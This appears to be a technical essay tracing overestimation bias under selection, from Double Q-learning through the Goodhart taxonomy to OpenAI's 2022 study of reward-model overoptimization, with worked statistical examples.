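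Thrun and Schwartz tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to a goal. The robot could make five movements and received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. They tried six ways of approximating the values. The most successful, which predicted values from stored examples, failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Two others never did better than random movement. In one of the networks, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Errors of this size are good evidence that the bias builds up. The failures at high discount factors are weaker evidence, because a high discount factor can make learning harder for other reasons, and Thrun and Schwartz did not run the same learners with the bias removed.

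They suggested several remedies. A designer who can estimate the bias could subtract it as a penalty on each action, or could train the network to predict low values where it has little data. The second idea resembles shrinkage, since it lowers the least certain estimates most. They also suggested relying more on rewards the agent has received and less on its own estimates. All of these reduce the overestimate, but the agent still uses the same estimates to choose an action and to judge how good that action is.

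### Choosing with one set of estimates and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt separated these two jobs. His *double estimator* divides the data at random into two sets, A and B, and estimates the value of every action from each set. It finds the action with the highest estimate in A, then reports the estimate of that action from B. The errors in B are independent of those in A, so an action that came first in A through a lucky error is no more likely than any other to have a lucky error in B. The estimate from B therefore equals the chosen action's true value on average:

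E[B's estimate of the chosen action] = E[true value of the chosen action] ≤ highest true value

This removes the overestimate, but Q-learning needs the value of the best action, and the action chosen from A is not always the best. The double estimator is therefore too low on average, by the average difference between the true values of the best action and the chosen one. In the best-of-100 example, the highest score averages 1.04 above the best true value available, while a second, independent score for the same winner would average 0.73 below it.

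In his doctoral thesis, *Insights in reinforcement learning*, van Hasselt (2011) illustrates both biases with dice. Two ordinary dice each have an expected value of 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages 4.47. The double estimator picks the die that rolled higher and rolls it again, and this second roll averages 3.5, which is correct. If one die is replaced with a die that always shows six, the higher of the two rolls is always six, so the ordinary maximum is exactly right. The double estimator then averages only 5.79, because it picks the ordinary die when both show six and a random tie-break favours that die. Neither method is better in every case. Waltz (2022) cites statistical work going back to 1968 which shows that, for various distributions, no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists.

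Unlike the posterior mean, the double estimator does not need a prior distribution or a known noise variance. Its disadvantage is that it divides the data. Suppose the chooser in the best-of-100 example has two independent scores for each option. Choosing by their average gives an expected true value of 2.05. Choosing by the first score and keeping the second for evaluation gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, but lowers the expected true value to 1.77.

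### Double Q-learning and the roulette experiment

Double Q-learning avoids most of this drawback by splitting the data for learning but not for acting. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates one of them at random at each step. If it picks Q₁, it finds the action with the highest Q₁ value in the next state and uses the Q₂ value of that action in the target. If it picks Q₂, the tables swap roles. In van Hasselt's experiments, the agent chose actions by the average of the two tables, so its behaviour drew on all its experience. He also proved that, with a finite table and under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, both tables converge to the correct values. Ordinary Q-learning converges too, so what matters in practice is how long the bias lasts.

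Van Hasselt's main example is roulette. The agent can place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away, which is worth $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and after each bet the agent is back in the same state with the same choices. Van Hasselt used a discount factor of 0.95, updated all 171 actions in each of 100,000 trials, and averaged the results over ten experiments. Ordinary Q-learning's final estimates for the value of each bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning's estimates came close to the correct values much sooner, with no significant underestimation.

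Roulette is close to a worst case for Q-learning because it has many actions of nearly equal value, its payoffs are very noisy, and the inflated maximum feeds directly into the targets of the same state. The learning rate also matters. In this version, each value is the plain average of all its targets so far. If early luck has pushed all the bets up to about the same value x, the next target is roughly 0.95x, which barely lowers an average over thousands of trials. x then falls in proportion to n^(−0.05), where n is the number of trials, so ten times as many trials lower it by only about 11%. With a learning rate that gave more weight to recent targets, van Hasselt got values between $9.58 and $9.64, which are still far too high.

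The second experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to walk between opposite corners. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, a loss of 1 on average, and the goal gave +5. The best route takes five actions and earns an average of 0.2 per step. Over 10,000 runs, Double Q-learning chose better actions and earned much more per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the correct 0.36.

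This is possible because an agent only needs to get the order of its actions right. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that an overestimate which is the same for every action does not change the agent's choices. Uneven overestimates can lead it to choose a worse action. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and another leads to a room with ten further actions, each truly worth −0.2. If the estimates in the room have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of them averages 0.57, and the agent will tend to enter the room. It will overestimate other states with many actions or noisy rewards in the same way.

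Double Q-learning can therefore improve the agent's choices. In a single best-of-n selection, rescoring the winner with a second reward model would, like shrinkage, correct the reported value without changing which answer is selected.

### How independent the second estimate has to be

The argument for the double estimator depends on the two sets of errors being independent. If the errors are normal with equal variances and correlation ρ, the second estimate keeps a fraction ρ of the overestimate. With ρ = 0.5, the winner's second score in the best-of-100 example would still be 0.89 too high on average.

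This matters for Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues developed for neural networks. It trains only one network, which chooses the action, and an older copy of that network evaluates it, so the two are likely to share many errors. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of values, each used to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation compared with Double DQN and gave better overall performance. They tried two separate networks and a single network with two outputs. Both reduced overestimation, but the single network performed more reliably, even though its two sets of values were less independent.

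Removing the upward bias can leave a downward bias. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-learning* shows that this underestimation may create several stable but non-optimal sets of values on which learning can settle. It proposes a partial fix that bounds the target.

### What the two papers cite

Thrun and Schwartz derived the bias from the properties of the maximum and did not use a name for it from another field. Nearly all of their 20 references are on reinforcement learning, neural networks and robot control, and none is about auctions, decision analysis or selection bias in statistics. The name "optimizer's curse" dates from 2006, so they could not have used it, but the paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell was already 22 years old.

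Van Hasselt cites work on both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse. He credits Smith and Winkler with the proof that the highest estimate is biased, and generalizes that proof in a supplement. For the winner's curse, he cites Capen and colleagues and a 1988 survey by the economist Richard Thaler. He also cites a 2004 economics paper on overoptimism and Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions, from which the bias follows. His 24 references do not include the statistical work on regression to the mean and shrinkage, or the work on estimating the highest expected value that Waltz later cited.

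In "Double Q-learning" (2010), van Hasselt wrote that previous work had overlooked the overestimation caused by the maximum in Q-learning. Thrun and Schwartz had described it in 1993, but the paper doesn't cite them. The 2015 paper on Double DQN cites both accounts and combines them. Thrun and Schwartz had attributed the bias to errors in function approximation, and van Hasselt to random rewards and transitions, but any inaccuracy in the values can produce it.

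Van Hasselt wrote that, as far as he knew, the double estimator was new. In his thesis, he cites a 2007 paper in which Mannor and colleagues had already proposed splitting an agent's experience into one set for choosing actions and another for evaluating them. According to the thesis, they claimed that the split removes the bias, but van Hasselt proved that it can leave a negative one.

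## The Goodhart taxonomy of 2017 and 2018 and its sources

Van Hasselt brought the optimizer's curse from decision analysis into reinforcement learning. A few years later, writers on AI risk, mostly on the forum LessWrong and related sites, also borrowed it and connected it with Goodhart's law. Scott Garrabrant proposed the name "regressional Goodhart" in a forum post in December 2017, and he and David Manheim used it in their 2018 paper.

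### Lewis on diverging tails

In *Why the tails come apart* (2014), Gregory Lewis asked why people who are extreme in one respect are seldom equally extreme in another that correlates with it. The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good, but they are not the best players of their time. One explanation is that a helpful trait becomes harmful beyond some point. Extreme height, for example, might make a basketball player less agile. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common but doubted they could explain a pattern found almost everywhere.

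His own explanation uses the shape of a scatter plot. The points for two correlated quantities roughly fill an ellipse, and because an ellipse has rounded ends, the point furthest to the right is not also the highest.

He also gave an example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent and normally distributed traits. Suppose that ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average, but the most conscientious of them will typically be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average in that trait, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3.0 above. If wealth is the sum of the two scores, the richest of the ten averages 5.5 and the richest of the 500 averages 6.0. The richest person is therefore probably not one of the ten most intelligent.

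Someone who picked a rich person by intelligence would face a shortfall here but would not, on average, overestimate that person's wealth. Conscientiousness is independent of intelligence, so people with an intelligence score of 4 have an average wealth of 4.

Lewis wrote that the plot illustrates both the winner's curse and regression to the mean if one axis is an estimated effect and the other is the actual effect. He also gave a rule for the size of the regression, but he wrote R-squared where he needed the correlation r. When r is 0.5, a predictor 4 standard deviations above average implies an outcome 2 above average, and the predictor accounts for a quarter of the variance, not half as he stated.

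He applied the argument to charities. The charity that evaluators rate highest is probably not the best one, but nobody knows which of the others is better, so "your best bet remains your estimate."

### Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's curse"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. In the Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse*, he considers an AI system that searches for actions that score high on U, a measure its designers hoped would match their true values, V. The search will tend to find actions for which U is higher than V. This happens even if the system has no preference for errors, because an upward error is one way U can be high.

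One of his examples shows how much harm unequal noise can do. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their values have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate averages about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. Someone who picks the action with the highest of the ten estimates will choose a losing one about 90% of the time.

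In Smith and Winkler's model, an estimate is wrong because the analyst had limited time and money, and further study would correct it. Yudkowsky was also concerned about errors in the definition of the goal. Suppose designers tell a system to pursue a target T, defined in terms of human brains, that they hope captures V. As the system learns more, its estimate U gets closer to T and the overestimates caused by ignorance disappear, but any difference between T and V remains. A more capable system also searches more options, so it is more likely to find one where the difference is large.

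Yudkowsky acknowledged that optimizing a proxy is not always harmful. He credited Garrabrant with pointing out that when two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other. He added that nobody had yet convincingly explained exactly when Goodhart's curse applies.

### From three levels to four categories

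*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a forerunner of the taxonomy, was cited in other LessWrong posts by October 2017. It splits Yudkowsky's curse into three mechanisms. The first is "regressing to the mean", illustrated with the equal-variance normal model used in the best-of-100 calculation. The top scorer's proxy value overestimates its true value, and choosing the top scorer among a million options yields a lower true value than picking a one-in-a-million option directly. With equal variances, the top scorer has an expected true value of about 3.4, while the best of the million options averages about 4.9.

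Garrabrant's post of December 2017 has four mechanisms. He illustrated them with basketball in MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked:

- Regressional: choosing by a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random person who is 7 feet tall would probably not be as good.
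- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, its usual relationship with the goal may not hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the proxy does not raise the goal if the proxy does not cause it. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practising.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

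Garrabrant's post models the proxy U as the goal V plus noise X, or U = V + X. It lists regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and Lewis's diverging tails as examples of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant called it by far the most benign of the four effects but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy differs at all from the goal.

He advised choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, and looking for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. To estimate the chosen option's true value accurately, he suggested either calculating its expected true value given its score, or scoring it again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. Kelley had used the first method in the 1920s, and van Hasselt's double estimator similarly uses a second set of estimates.

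The post gives regressional Goodhart two meanings. When the proxy U is an estimate of the true value V, the effect is an overestimate. When U merely correlates with V, Garrabrant compared the top few percent of options by proxy with the top few percent by true value, and the effect is a shortfall in true value. In the normal model with equal variances, the average true value is 2.67 for the top 1% by true value and 1.88 for the top 1% by proxy. The basketball example also concerns a shortfall, because height in inches is not an estimate of basketball ability and so cannot overestimate it.

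### Regressional and extremal Goodhart compared

Regressional and extremal Goodhart result from selection alone. Causal Goodhart also requires someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with goals of their own.

We can tell regressional from extremal Goodhart by how the expected true value changes with the score. In the normal model, it rises along a straight line with slope b, however high the score. In an extremal failure, the line bends or breaks at scores higher than those people saw when they judged the proxy good.

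*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which selecting for a high proxy value works at first, then fails with little warning. The proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. The true value equals the proxy, except that it is 0 when the proxy is 1,000. The correlation between them is 0.994. If we draw numbers at random and keep the highest, the expected true value at first rises with the number of draws, reaching about 940 with 30 draws. But with 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance of drawing the number 1,000 at least once, and the expected true value falls to about 370.

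A second example in the post modifies the normal model by allowing only points inside a large circle around the average. The circle makes little difference at moderate scores, where stronger selection still produces higher true values. At scores close to the edge, true values can't be high. If the radius is 5, an option with a score of 4 can have a true value of up to 3, but an option with a score of 4.9 cannot have one above 1. With enough draws, the winner has a score of nearly 5 and a true value near 0, whereas without the circle its expected true value would have kept rising.

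Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal failure. One is an oversimplified model of the relationship between proxy and goal. Suppose that the goal V depends on the proxy score U as V = U − 0.1U², and that people have only seen scores between −1 and 1. In that range V is never more than 0.1 away from U, so they might reasonably leave out the squared term. But V peaks at 2.5 when the score is 5, and falls back to 0 when the score is 10.

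The other cause is a real change in the relationship beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built to measure. Even someone who had learned the correct relationship between measured wind speed and damage at lower speeds would misjudge the damage in such winds.

Choosing the highest-scoring option works for regressional Goodhart but can be disastrous for extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* describes an alternative called *quantilization*. The chooser starts with a source of options whose average error they trust to be small, and picks at random from the top fraction f by score. If the average error across all the options is at most c, the average error among the top fraction is at most c/f, because at worst that fraction contains all the error. For example, if c is 0.01 and f is 1%, the expected overestimate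 is at most 1.

When the noise is harmless, this protection lowers the expected true value of the choice. In the normal model with equal variances, a random pick from the top 1% has an expected true value of 1.88, while the top scorer among 1,000 options has 2.29. A chooser therefore needs to know whether they face regressional or extremal Goodhart, and moderate scores may not reveal which. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the two to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour can change suddenly.

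### How the citations changed

Garrabrant's post linked to Smith and Winkler's paper. The 2018 paper gives only one other name for regressional Goodhart, "Tails come apart", and cites Lewis for it. It has seven references: Goodhart's 1975 paper, Garrabrant's post, an article comparing Goodhart's law with the similar Campbell's law, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Lewis's essay, Campbell's own paper on social indicators, and a German book on incentives that backfire. None of them is about regression to the mean, auctions or decision analysis, and the paper doesn't mention that anyone had already worked out the effect mathematically.

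The remaining name does not fit the paper's model very well. Manheim and Garrabrant add noise to the goal to get the metric, so a high metric overstates the goal. In the wealth example, Lewis adds the extra factor to the predictor to get the outcome, which produces a shortfall without an overestimate.

They also changed the selection rule from picking the option with the highest metric to accepting every option whose metric is above a threshold, as in Brown's 1974 note on investment projects. If the threshold admits the top 1% in the normal model with equal variances, the accepted options have an average metric of 3.77 and an average true value of 1.88.

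A year later, Demski and Garrabrant restored the credit to Smith and Winkler. They explained the effect by saying that an unbiased estimate of y given x is no longer unbiased when we select for the best x. This is correct if "unbiased" means what it does in Smith and Winkler's theorem. It would be wrong if the estimate were the average y among options with that x, because selecting by x doesn't change that average.

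The references in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) go back further. Worley cites Harrison and March for the observation that people who choose by estimates tend to be disappointed, and Smith and Winkler for the bias that causes this. Worley also cites a 2009 article by Chen and Dyer in a petroleum engineering journal, on projects that firms select by forecasts, and a 2008 report by Robert Marks on a "satisficer's curse", which affects people who accept any option that seems good enough.

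Worley treats Goodhart's curse and regressional Goodhart as the same thing. Worley argues that if developers choose changes to an AI system by how well aligned it then appears, the curse will reliably make the system diverge from human values. The optimizer's curse implies only that the system will be less aligned than it appears. In the normal model, stronger selection for apparent alignment still increases expected alignment. Worley would need one of the other three Goodhart categories to show that selection reduces alignment, but sets them aside on the grounds that Goodhart's curse is enough.

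### Does the relationship collapse?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one where optimization causes a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between the goal and the proxy. Whether regressional Goodhart fits this definition depends on how we measure the relationship.

Take the normal model with equal variances, where the shrinkage factor b is 0.5. As before, we can write the true value as

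V = bU + W

where W is independent of the score and has a variance of 0.5. Selecting options by score changes the spread of U among those that remain, but it has no effect on b or W. If the scores of the remaining options have variance s, the correlation between score and true value is

correlation = b√s / √(b²s + Var(W))

With no selection, the variance of the scores, s, is 2 and the correlation is 0.71. For the top 1%, the cut-off is c = 2.326 standard deviations above the average, and the scores above it average λ = 2.665 standard deviations above the overall average. The variance of a standard normal quantity above a cut-off is 1 + cλ − λ², or about 0.097 here. Multiplying this by the original variance of 2 gives an s of 0.194, so the correlation is 0.30.

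| Options kept | Standard deviation of scores | Slope of the line | Average true value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 0.58 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 0.44 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.5 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The slope stays the same at every level of selection. An extra point of score predicts an extra half a point of true value among the top 0.1%, just as it does among all the options. The correlation falls because the remaining options have similar scores, while W varies as much as before.

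Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and it does not depend on the scores being high. The correlation among the bottom 1% of scores is also 0.30. Among the middle 1%, where the scores are almost identical, it is less than 0.01. If a fall in correlation were enough for a Goodhart effect, choosing options with average scores would produce a larger effect than choosing those with the highest scores.

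The lower correlation still matters to anyone choosing from a shortlist. The score accounts for half of the variance in true value among all the options, but only about 9% among the top 1%. After narrowing the field to the top 1%, a chooser can usually learn more about which option is best from a second measurement than from the original scores.

### The objection that it is not Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) argues that regressional Goodhart should not be in the taxonomy. Height was always an imperfect measure of basketball ability, but if a 7-foot player is better on average than a 6′3″ player, it is as good a measure among very tall people as it was before anyone selected by it. Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes," and the relationship between height and ability has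 not collapsed in this example.

The post describes two broader definitions of Goodhart's law. Under the first, the law covers any failed attempt to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy, which would include regressional Goodhart. Under the second, it covers only failures beyond the "irreducible error" that comes from using an imperfect proxy. The post argues for the second definition because the law is usually a warning about things going unexpectedly wrong. It grants that people may find diverging tails surprising, and that regressional Goodhart could be a useful category if it meant an error larger than they would naively expect. It adds that correlations usually fall under range restriction, but says Garrabrant probably didn't have this in mind.

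The calculation above supports the objection as it applies to the relationship between score and true value. Regressional Goodhart fits better with the popular version of the law, in which a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure." As an estimate of true value, the raw score is right on average across all the options but 1.88 too high on average among the top 1%. In this sense the score becomes a worse measure for the options people choose. But any option with such a high score would have the same expected error even if nobody had selected it.

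Manheim replied that his later work "either admits your points, or addresses them," and recommended the 2018 paper and some later posts on the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart. He did not directly answer the argument about irreducible error. The 2018 paper had already conceded part of that argument in a footnote saying that the categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* had also named the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the original law.

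*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional Goodhart as a more serious practical problem. It describes the effect as unavoidable when a system optimizes a fixed, imperfect metric without limit, and recommends either limiting how hard the system optimizes or using a metric that adapts, for example through human oversight. In the normal model, a more accurate metric improves choices but weaker optimization worsens them, so the case for weaker optimization depends on the risk of extremal or adversarial failures.

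Another proposal, *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, treats every kind of Goodhart failure as a mistaken inference about what causes what. The overestimate would fit this scheme, since reading a raw score as an estimate of true value is a mistaken inference. The shortfall fits less easily, because a chooser who draws correct conclusions from a noisy score will still often miss the best option.

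The dispute is mostly about terminology, but the term "Goodhart effect" can mislead readers. Someone who hears that an AI system suffers from one may expect further optimization to do harm, even when the noise is independent and normal.

### "It cannot be avoided" and "just use Bayes"

Two texts that Garrabrant co-wrote appear to contradict each other. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat: "just use Bayes!"

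Separating the overestimate from the shortfall resolves most of the disagreement. As in the best-of-100 example, shrinking the scores removes the overestimate but not the shortfall, which no one can avoid with only these scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 claim that selecting by an imperfect proxy necessarily selects for noise is still too strong. It is true in their model, where the noise is independent of the true value. The shrunken score bU is also an imperfect proxy, but its error, W, is independent of the score, so choosing a high bU does not select for error. Lewis's wealth example works the same way, with intelligence in place of the shrunken score and conscientiousness in place of W.

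Demski and Garrabrant also give a case in which Bayesian estimation reduces the shortfall. The true value y is normally distributed with variance 1, and the score x is either y + 10 or y − 10, with equal probability. A score of 13 could come from a true value of 3 or 23, but 23 is so unlikely that the true value is almost certainly 3. A score of −7 also points to a true value of 3. The chooser can therefore remove nearly all the noise by subtracting 10 from positive scores and adding 10 to negative ones.

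Someone who took the highest raw score would only ever pick an option whose noise was +10. Out of 100 options, they would in effect be choosing the best of about 50, with an expected true value of about 2.25. The Bayesian chooser can pick from all 100 and expects 2.51. The linear shrinkage formula would not help, because the noise has a variance of 100 and the formula would multiply every score by 1/101, leaving the order unchanged. The formula uses only the variance of the noise, whereas the Bayesian calculation uses the whole distribution.

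Demski and Garrabrant see two problems with the Bayesian solution. The calculation is often too difficult, and the result is only trustworthy if the prior describes the world realistically. Yudkowsky had made a stronger version of the second objection on Arbital. He argued that if the prior or the noise estimates are badly wrong somewhere, a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find those errors.

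In his example with ten actions, a chooser who knows that five of the estimates have a standard deviation of $100 will shrink those estimates heavily and usually avoid the losing actions. If the chooser wrongly believes that all ten estimates are equally noisy, and starts with the same prior for every action, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. The chooser will still pick a losing action about 90% of the time, but will wrongly believe they have corrected for the optimizer's curse.

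## The 2022 OpenAI study of reward-model overoptimization

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrated regressional Goodhart with examples and a simple model, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later tried to measure it. They recorded how the true value of a language model's answers changes as optimization against a reward model gets stronger, and they proved a short lemma about the part of that change that noise could explain. The paper came out in 2022 and was published in a machine-learning conference's proceedings the next year. Its models are small by current standards, but researchers still use the study's design.

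### A reward model as the judge

The experiments started from GPT-3 models that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project as the gold reward model. The language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. The researchers set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

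The labels contained no random error, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the better one. Any noise in a proxy's scores therefore came from the proxy's limits, such as its size and the amount of training data.

A reward model learns only the differences between answers' scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set the average score of the starting model's answers to 0 for every reward model and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A standard formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first answer is better. The researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought these probabilities closest to the gold model's.

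They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a common algorithm that changes the model in small steps, and most runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Results for a single prompt are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12M proxy gave its highest score among ten answers to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The gold model is therefore also an imperfect measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments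 measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### The two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses.

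Plotted against d, which is a square root, the normal model's predictions are almost straight lines. In that model the winner's score and its true value are both proportional to Mₙ, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Dividing Mₙ by d gives 1.30 for n = 10, 1.32 for n = 100 and about 1.35 for n = 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no method of choosing among normally distributed rewards can gain more than √2 × d standard deviations, or 1.41 × d, so best-of-n comes close to the limit. With equal variances, the true value rises by about 0.93 per unit of d at n = 100 and the proxy score by about 1.87. The first slope divided by the second is the shrinkage factor b. The normal model has nothing that corresponds to a positive β.

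To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, α − 2βd, to zero. The peak is at

d = α/(2β)

where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gold score is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence of the peak.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 answers. If a better proxy halves β, the peak gold score doubles to 2.5, but the divergence at the peak quadruples to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers to reach. An experiment can therefore fail to find a decline because it stops too early.

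The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. Gao and colleagues point out that the curve's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimization. They kept it because versions with a finite initial slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

The best-of-n curve has better support. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the curve predicted the new results well.

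Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data also improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A 6B language model started from a higher gold score than a 1.2B model and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

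Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold score. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting model's answers, so its average gold score depends on how gold and proxy scores are related among those answers. Reinforcement learning can also make new kinds of answer common, and the two scores may be related differently for those answers.

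### Later experiments with the same design

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the main trends with openly available models and a 7B gold model. But with accurate labels, they found it hard to observe a decline under best-of-n, which they ran up to n = 12,500. They could see the decline after mislabelling 25% of the comparisons, roughly the rate at which human judges disagree. The formula for the peak suggests that, with accurate labels, the peak may have been beyond the 8.4 nats they reached.

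Coste and colleagues also trained groups of five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. Under best-of-n with noisy labels, averaging the five scores did not prevent a decline, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the proxies did. Such a penalty would help little if all answers had equally noisy scores. Its success suggests that the proxies were much less reliable for some answers than for others, contrary to the normal model. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced the decline, and combining them with a small KL penalty removed it.

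Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used summaries of Reddit posts and took GPT-4's judgements as the true value. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, had a similar error. The results therefore support a peak but do not show that the logarithmic form is correct.

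Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of training data by measuring the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. They used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit was no better statistically than one using log M, but both were far better than a straight line in M. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 22%.

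### The lemma and its proof

Gao and colleagues introduce regressional Goodhart with a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, and state the shrinkage formula for this proxy as a lemma. The lemma requires the gold reward X to be normally distributed, and the noise Z to be either normally distributed or always within a small distance δ of its mean.

When X and Z are both normal, the formula is the standard conditional mean of one normal variable given another. The proof consists of the variances and covariance of X and X + Z, followed by an appeal to standard properties of normal distributions. Kelley used the same formula for test scores.

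The small-noise case takes more work. Set both means to zero, and let σ² be the variance of X and τ² that of Z. Write f for the density of X and g for the density of Z. If the proxy score is c and the noise is z, the gold reward must be c − z, so

E[X | X + Z = c] = c − ∫ z f(c − z) g(z) dz / ∫ f(c − z) g(z) dz

Because z is always small, f(c − z) is close to f(c) − z f′(c). Putting this into the upper integral gives f(c) times the mean of Z, which is zero, minus f′(c) times τ². The lower integral is approximately f(c). Therefore

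E[X | X + Z = c] ≈ c + τ² f′(c)/f(c)

The proof uses the assumption that X is normal only after this step. For a normal density, f′(c)/f(c) is −c/σ², so the right-hand side becomes c(1 − τ²/σ²). When τ² is much smaller than σ², this nearly equals the shrinkage formula, c × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The expression f′(c)/f(c) is the slope of log f. The line of the proof before normality is assumed is therefore a first-order form of the Eddington–Tweedie correction, which adds the noise variance τ² times the slope of the log density to the score. Gao and colleagues do not make this comparison. Tweedie's formula uses the density of the observed scores and is exact for normal noise, whereas the line in the proof uses the density of the true values and is an approximation for small noise of any shape. The two densities differ by roughly order τ², and the slope is multiplied by τ², so swapping them changes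 the result only by order τ⁴. The comparison also shows that the small-noise argument works for any smooth distribution of true values, although the lemma states it only for normal ones.

As a check, suppose X is standard normal and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. For a proxy score of 3, the exact expected gold reward is 2.79, the shrinkage formula gives 2.77, and the first-order line gives 2.75. At a score of 10, the shrinkage formula gives 9.23, which is impossible because the gold reward cannot be more than 0.5 below the score. The lemma guarantees that the approximation becomes accurate at any fixed score as the noise shrinks, but for a given amount of noise it gets worse at the extreme scores that strong optimization selects.

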